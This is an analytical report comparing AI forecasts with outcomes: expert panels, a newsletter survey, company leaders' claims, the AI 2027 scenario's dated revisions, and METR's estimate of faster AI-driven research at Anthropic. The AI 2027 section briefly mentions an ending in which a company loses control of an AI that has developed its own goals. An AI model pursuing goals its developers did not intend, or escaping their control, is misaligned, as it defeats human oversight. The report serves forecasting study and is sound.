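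These medians are close to a forecast that ignores AI's progress. Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the prize's first 25 years. At that rate, the chance that somebody solves another within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25), or about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median expert's forecasts for those years are therefore what one would expect if AI helped with the next solution but did not make it come any sooner. Only the forecast for 2040 is clearly higher, at 60% compared with 46% at the historical rate.

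The experts' forecasts also varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 30% to 81%. Disagreement of this size was normal for the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

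Some panellists gave low probabilities because of the Clay Institute's procedures rather than their views on AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and it took more than seven years to award the only one it has given. Many panellists thought this made the early dates almost impossible to meet, however good the mathematics. A solution from September 2026 cannot win the prize before September 2028, so a panellist who gave 10% by 2027 for this reason was forecasting how the institute would handle the award.

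Todd, who was also on the panel, had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he was more bullish than most panellists on other questions. Yet he gave a Millennium solution only a 7% chance by December 2027, lower than the median expert's estimate, and now calls his figure "woefully off". If the question resolves as yes, his Brier score will be (0.07 − 1)² = 0.86, compared with 0.81 for someone who said 10%.

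Forecasters on Metaculus did not expect faster progress either. In June 2026, a month after the unit distance result, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035. However, only 17 people had answered, and the question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

### Known answers and new results

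Todd gives two reasons for his 7%. He did not expect AI to master FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers, as fast as it did. He also thought there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having an original insight.

Many panellists expected the same gap, and they had a reasonable argument for it. Known techniques are enough for benchmark problems, which have all been solved already, but famous problems stay open because those techniques have failed on them. It seemed to follow that a solver would have to invent new concepts, and panellists saw little sign that AI could. A mathematician on the panel pointed out that an Olympiad problem is meant to take a gifted school student an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career without being solved. One expert wrote that AI could already get new results by applying known methods,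 but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

The way companies train AI gave them another reason. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers therefore need a way to score each attempt. They can compare an attempt with the answer if it is known, but an open problem has no known answer. One panellist thought training a system to surpass expert mathematicians might be a different kind of problem from training it to match them. Several others said AI would need entirely new architectures, because large language models only match patterns.

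Panellists who gave high probabilities replied that mathematics is unusually easy to verify. A proof can be checked without knowing beforehand how it will go, and a computer can do the checking if the proof is written in a language such as Lean. A developer could therefore reward a system for correct proofs of statements that nobody has proved before. These panellists mostly expected gradual improvements to language models, combined with proof checkers and human mathematicians, to be enough. The Riemann proof fits that description well, since a language model found it with a mathematician's guidance and a computer checked it. The sceptics were right that open problems are harder than benchmark problems, but wrong to infer that AI would need a different kind of system, or decades, to move from benchmark problems to open ones.

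In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would need "a year or year and a half". In June the president of the Clay Institute said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about any of the problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panellists with high forecasts often cited the DeepMind statement as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts generally ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company produced the solution twenty months after the DeepMind statement.

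Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of large language models, called it "pure fantasy".

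## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 by panels, the public and company leaders

The experts who gave AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030 belong to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. About once a month, panellists answer five or six questions on what AI can do, who uses it and what effects it has. Some of the first questions had deadlines at the end of 2025. AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter, collected forecasts for the same date in a separate survey. The heads of the largest AI companies also made public predictions for 2025 and 2026.

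### Who answered

The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 339 experts had completed at least one survey by November 2025: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 a year if they complete all twelve surveys. Superforecasters receive half as much, although the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey and the median expert spent 44.

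People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, while employees of the top AI laboratories fell from 18% to 8%. The institute weighted the answers to correct for these differences, which hardly changed the results.

An expert's field made little difference either. The institute compared groups of experts 408 times and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's launch post, notes that this casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptical of AI progress and AI company staff are optimistic about it. But the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

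AI Digest's 421 respondents came mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and began answering in December 2024. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, analysed their answers. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had put the date at 2047. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

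### Forecasts and results

The OSWorld benchmark tests AI systems on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) uses difficult programming problems.

To measure an AI system's time horizon, the research organisation METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, then tests the system on all of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the length of the task. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success. It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, which people quote more often.

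| Measure and deadline | Who forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Panel experts | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Panel's public sample | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Panel experts | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Panel's public sample | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
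| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | Panel experts | 14% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | Panel experts | 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
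| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Epoch AI supplied the results for the AI Digest questions. The later FrontierMath score and the results for LiveCodeBench Pro, AI-assisted work and 2026 revenue come from Todd, who scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in October 2026.

The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro looks like its worst miss, though the score depends on very few problems. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* noted that the set had 15 hard problems and that the best models had solved one each when the panel was answering. The median forecast of 14% therefore meant about two problems by the end of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five within weeks, or 33%, which was the median expert's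 forecast for the end of 2030. The reader thought this a smaller advance than it appeared, since the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, but it still came years earlier than the panel had forecast.

### Why the AI Digest respondents came closer

The FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 is the only result in the table that both groups forecast. The panel should have had the advantage because it answered in the summer of 2025, about half a year after AI Digest's survey opened. But its median expert's forecast was ten points too low, while the AI Digest median was almost exact.

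Some of that precision was luck, because two opposite errors partly cancelled when AI Digest combined the answers. When the survey opened, the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. Later that December, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored about 24% in the company's own tests. Epoch AI found that the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, while the median made after it was about 10% too high.

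The institute gave the panellists a different starting number, a best score of 19% as of 16 April. It came from Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower scores than the companies' own. One panellist noted that the record had been rising by around five points every couple of months. At that rate it would have reached about 39% by the end of the year, so the median expert would have done better by assuming that rate would continue. Many panellists expected progress to slow. Some thought the fastest gains were over, and others doubted that language models could handle advanced mathematics or that companies cared enough about it to keep trying. In August, after the panellists had answered, a Google model scored 29%, just two points below the median forecast for the end of the year.

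The AI Digest respondents' belief that powerful AI was coming soon is a less convincing explanation, because those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later. All the respondents had chosen to answer detailed questions about AI benchmarks, so they may simply have followed the scores more closely than a prominent economist or policy researcher would.

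The panel's error for 2025 was also modest relative to the uncertainty it stated. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the score would exceed 41.3%, and the result was just below that, at 40.7%. The panel's forecasts for later years were much worse. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the score would exceed 70% by the end of 2027, and expected 75% by the end of 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. AI Digest did not ask about those years, so its respondents might have missed them just as badly.

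Its respondents were not close on everything. Epoch AI judged their benchmark forecasts mostly good when the OSWorld result stood at 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled their error. OSWorld's tasks also change continually, so scores from different months are hard to compare. Their Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some expected companies to avoid publicising high scores in hacking. They were too optimistic about SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, where they expected 88% and the best model reached 80.9%. They came close on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems on which a strong human solution scores 1, predicting 1.1 when the result was 1.13.

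The analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI made the opposite mistake from the panel. In May 2025 the analyst expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later blamed the error partly on reading too much into o3.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, but the weapons rating could also rise if a model gave substantial help to people with only basic training, a possibility they had underrated.

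### Revenue and AI at work

The AI Digest respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group, yet they underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. The question was about annualised revenue, which is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Some respondents may have confused it with sales over the whole year, but few of their written explanations suggest this.

The starting figure was also wrong. AI Digest gave annualised revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for around $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest is because revenue grew faster than expected, rising by a factor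 of almost five in a year.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, which means respondents were slightly too cautious. For revenue, only 58% did.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey but still made this mistake. In a review for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported forecasting too high on almost every benchmark but far too low on revenue, at $17 billion. Enthusiasts are more often accused of overrating AI's usefulness. Cotra underestimated only one benchmark, FrontierMath, in a forecast made on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3.

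Forecasts of 2026 revenue also tended to be too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, which had already proved too low by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when by Todd's count Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Cotra expected $110 billion by December for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies was much higher, at $225 billion, and Todd thinks it may prove to be his one forecast that was too optimistic.

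The panel's forecast for AI use at work was too low because it started from a baseline that was itself too low. The institute told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours in September 2024, and the median expert predicted 4% by the end of 2025. The researchers behind the 2% figure later revised it to 4.1%, which meant that AI use had already passed the median forecast in September 2024. The experts still overestimated growth, since the median forecast implied that the share would double and it rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%.

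Their longer-term forecasts for work may prove accurate. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the share at 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate as since 2024, it will reach about 9% at the end of 2027 and 19% at the end of 2030, close to the median expert's forecasts of 8% and 18%. If it instead grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach only about 12% by 2030, closer to the public's forecast of 10%. The usage figures come from surveys in which people report their own use of AI, and a small revision could again change the comparison.

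AI Digest's respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. They predicted 2%, but the figure was about 0.6%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on national output or employment.

### How the panel's beliefs moved

The panel questions the same people each time, so it can distinguish a change of mind from a change of respondents more easily than a survey that recruits new people. Sarma and colleagues hope it will also show which experts respond best to new evidence.

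In the spring of 2026, nine months after the first wave, the institute repeated a question for the first time, asking again how important AI would be to society by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the political forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

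| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' average moved by only a fifth of a level, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Superforecasters moved most. In the first wave they most often expected AI to be a technology of the decade, and by the eighth they most often expected it to be a technology of the century. By then the gap between them and the experts had more than halved, while the public had fallen further behind both groups.

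Forecasts about society in 2040 may reasonably have moved this little even though AI had quickly beaten the panel's benchmark forecasts, because someone can be surprised by a mathematics score without changing their view of how much AI will alter daily life. The panel's forecasts of capability better indicate whether the panel had caught up with AI progress.

In the same survey, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months to go. Todd had predicted 6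 hours, which he considered on track in October.

The experts still expected a slowdown. Their median forecast was that the horizon would slightly more than double in the eight months to the end of 2026. Reaching eight hours would then take only a little more than one further doubling, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030. Superforecasters expected it in 2028 and the public in 2037. Superforecasters, who had expected slower progress than experts in the 2022 tournament, now expected faster progress on this measure.

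METR warns that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Cotra's median forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, so METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long properly.

The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that beats a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the experts gave a median date of 2050. That date leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, so multiplying 80% by 50% gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050.

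In an earlier question, which caused more confusion, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that each best matched reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Several readers objected that these are different. An expert who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and 60% "moderate" would answer 23% for rapid progress while believing there is no chance that most panellists will choose it. The institute corrected its report in November 2025, and *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the problem in detail.

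Later waves have covered the consequences of AI. The ninth was about risks such as global catastrophe and cybercrime, and the tenth, in June and July 2026, was about possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert in the tenth wave expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 95 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Each forecast depends on the pace of AI progress, so only the version for the pace that occurs can be scored, and not for decades.

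### What company leaders predicted

The panel's launch post contrasted its forecasts with those of four company leaders, who all expected much faster progress. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* drew much the same contrast. Three predictions for 2025 were specific enough to check, at least roughly.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would join the workforce in 2025. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass "the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed.

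Musk's forecast is the clearest failure. By the end of 2025, AI was better than any person at some things, but not at everything. Even in mathematics, one of its strongest subjects, every AI system that won gold at that summer's Olympiad failed to solve the hardest problem.

Whether Amodei's forecast came true depends on whose code one counts. One panellist, who took him to mean all coding in the United States, called the forecast "a fantastic dud". A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, thought Amodei was probably wrong but would not have been surprised if the true share of code written by AI was quite high. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, but its share across all software is much harder to establish.

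Altman's forecast is the vaguest, since it might count as correct if a single company gave one agent useful work. If he meant that agents would visibly change what companies produce, he was wrong about 2025. Even by the second quarter of 2026, generative AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots, was saving workers only about 2.2% of their hours, according to The FRED Blog.

One of the five forecasts the ledger has settled was correct, but this is a poor guide to how accurate company leaders are. The ledger's editors choose "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be the most extreme. One of the four misses is Hinton's forecast about radiologists, and the only success, a bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who does not run an AI company. Scoring forecasts only as hits or misses also gives one that comes true a month late the same score as one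 that never does.

Todd looked at how late the leaders' predictions were and concluded that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have "done pretty well". By that rule, Amodei's 90% forecast should come true by September 2026 at the latest, which is plausible for the leading AI companies but doubtful for software as a whole.

The other two forecasts, by Altman and Musk, looked about a year ahead. If the rule scales with the length of the forecast, so that events take one to three times as long as predicted, both have until about the end of 2027 to come true, and neither yet counts for or against the rule. The rule's clearest success is in mathematics, where the head of Google DeepMind forecast a solution to a Millennium Prize problem. It took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as he had said, although he was talking about his own company and the solution came from OpenAI.

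Todd worked out the rule after the events, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. It is also very lenient on longer forecasts. A commenter on Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* noted that Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and was giving the same estimate about twenty months later. Under the scaled rule, the first prediction would not count as wrong until nine years after he made it. The same commenter pointed to Musk's long record of announcing that fully self-driving cars were close, which Todd's rule fits much less well than it fits the last 18 months of AI.

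It is too early to judge the company leaders' boldest predictions. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That May he said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Altman expects AGI before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. By contrast, the panel's median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between 2025 and the end of 2030, below the 6.8% that past growth would suggest. The experts underestimated progress on benchmarks, but that does not mean they will be wrong about jobs.

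### How far to discount commercial interest

Company leaders benefit financially when people believe that powerful AI is close, because their companies can then raise capital, sell products and hire more easily. They also face few consequences if a predicted date is wrong. The commenter on Todd's article therefore called their statements "a weak data point" and preferred forecasters outside the companies. This caution is reasonable when a leader gives a vague prediction with no evidence, because a listener cannot tell a sincere forecast from a sales pitch.

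Company leaders' interest in selling AI products is no reason to believe the opposite of what they predict, and it has no bearing on whether a dated forecast came true. Someone who modestly discounted the leaders' optimism would probably have come closer to the results on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro than the outside forecasters whom the commenter preferred, who have no AI products to sell. Outsiders also guessed too low on revenue, where one might expect company hype to mislead people most.

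Leaders also see results from models that their companies have not released, just as the contestant learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public. This gives them an advantage in forecasting what AI will be able to do in the next year or so. It helps much less with forecasting how quickly hospitals, banks and other customers will reorganise their work. Forecasts about agents in the workforce and unemployment depend on that speed, so it makes sense to give leaders' forecasts on these subjects less weight.

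Commercial interest cannot explain the differences between the leaders either. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has much the same reasons to promote AI as Musk does, but in August 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, "possibly the lower end of that".

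## AI 2027 and how often its authors changed their dates

*AI 2027* was as bold as most of the company leaders' predictions, but it gave dated figures that others could check, and its authors have since published their revisions and the reasons for them. They moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026, and by November 2026 they were again forecasting 2027 for the critical step.

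### The scenario

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow an invented American company called OpenBrain. The main events come in this order:

1. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them. With less publicity, coding and research agents begin to change those professions.
2. In early 2026, OpenBrain uses AI to automate much of its own coding.
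3. In mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI companies together in a national project.
4. In March 2027, AI overtakes the best human programmers. It then takes over AI research, and each generation helps to build the next. By the end of the year AI is superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task.

The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down and keeps control.

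The authors wrote the story one period at a time, asking what was most likely to happen next, and then scrapped the draft and started over. They also included specific details they thought improbable. Lifland told AXRP that they had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AI developing the particular goals it has in the story.

Writing a scenario this way tends to produce early dates, for the same reason that the most likely date tends to come before the median. Suppose each of ten steps will most likely take two months but takes three on average, because some drag on. A story built from the most likely times lasts 20 months, while the real sequence takes 30 on average. The authors' median dates for AGI were later than the story's (2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland), and in November 2025 they added a note to the scenario saying so.

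### Later dates in 2025

The group has used different milestones at different times, so its dates are easy to confuse. In the order in which the authors expect them to arrive, the main ones are:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
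- **AGI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also calls this "top-expert-dominating AI".

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Ryan Greenblatt's argument (Kokotajlo); errors in the old model and evidence that AI could slow programmers down (Lifland) |
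| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | New forecasting model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New forecasting model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 | METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic |

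Until August 2026, the authors had not settled whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Their forecasts since then assume no deliberate slowdown, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others.

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, moved his own dates later. He had thought much larger training runs might produce a sudden jump in ability during 2025, but GPT-5 was not such a jump. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo talked to Greenblatt that month, agreed with the direction of his argument and moved his own median for AGI to the end of 2029.

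GPT-5 was a reason to doubt the very fastest forecasts but not a sign of a slowdown, though some officials in Washington took it as one. According to Understanding AI, the longest tasks OpenAI's models could complete grew from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to three hours for GPT-5. That is a doubling time of less than four months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven.

In December the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the change came about because the authors now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. Their own dates hardly moved when the new model came out, since Lifland had already seen its interim results in November and Kokotajlo was already saying "around 2030".

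### How newspapers reported the delay

The new dates made headlines. The Guardian's was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error in the coverage:

- Some articles implied that the authors had once been confident that AI would reach a milestone such as AGI in 2027.
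- Some compared the old most likely year with a new median or a new output of the model, which made the delay look longer than it was.
- Some took the dates displayed on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when the site was using Lifland's later estimates by default.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, so there was a real delay to report. The group accepted some responsibility for the confusion because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first. In a reply to a reader, one author said they had written to every publication's contact address. Only one publication answered, and it denied any error in its article.

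### Grading the scenario

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first nine months of the scenario with events. It gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached it in October. The rise took about six months instead of about two, a pace of roughly a third.

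They then averaged across categories of prediction. Different ways of averaging gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, which they summarized as roughly 65%. They also calculated the mean (75%) and median (84%) of the individual predictions, which give more weight to categories with many predictions, but considered these a worse guide.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Progress on SWE-Bench Verified, the test of fixing software faults, was much slower than predicted. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Time horizons were either on schedule or well behind, depending on the comparison. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the authors'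 published curve, which contained an error.

AI 2027 did worst at predicting how much AI would speed up AI research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that by the authors' own estimate this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, and objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The objection matters because the scenario's leap to superintelligence depends on AI speeding up research. One author replied that company revenue had continued to rise and was now above the prediction. Revenue is fair evidence of how useful AI had become, but it does not show that research was going faster.

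The grade also gives a simple forecast. The scenario's year of explosive progress ran from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved their forecast to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

They put the pace nearer 75% by July and at 70–90% in August. Some of this improvement may come from a change in what they counted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which would include the poor result on SWE-Bench, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They also judged that the scenario was wrong about mid-2026, because there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects. Their largest measured error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion.

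### Earlier dates in 2026

The group reversed course in April because of METR's time horizons. METR had first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For more recent models, *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year. GPT-4 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2023 and o1 could complete 40-minute tasks in December 2024, which implies a doubling about every six months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling about every three and a half months after o1.

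The Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate measure that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, also shows faster progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI connects the speedup with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with AI companies' growing use of reinforcement learning.

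In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A steady trend shows how much each change matters. Suppose the 80% horizon is 1.5 hours, as it was in April, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate. At the new rate it takes 48 months, and reaching one year takes 42. So three quarters of the difference comes from the doubling time, which METR had measured, and a quarter from Kokotajlo's impression of one model. (The group's own model lets the doublings get faster, so its dates are earlier than these.)

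The authors were already unhappy with time horizons as a guide, since nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without its programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no help at all. The simplest version of this method assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate:

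time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is the current uplift and U is the uplift at which human programmers would no longer be worth keeping. Kokotajlo estimated u at 2, U at 20 and the doubling time of the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) at five months. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach U in May 2028.

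The forecast date depends heavily on u, the uplift from AI, and estimates of it varied widely. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic's employees had put their uplift at 4 on average, while METR had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in a study. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. With everything else unchanged, an uplift of 4 gives September 2027, and 1.04 gives spring 2030.

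All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The authors found this encouraging and wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident". Their dates became only slightly earlier.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Less than three months later they abandoned those dates. METR had sent staff to Anthropic from August to October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work, which drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised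 if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The earlier period it used for comparison falls almost entirely after the acceleration that Epoch AI found in April 2024, so the doubling is in addition to that acceleration.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this guess in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The speed-up of research was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in February it had been further behind the scenario than any of the other predictions.

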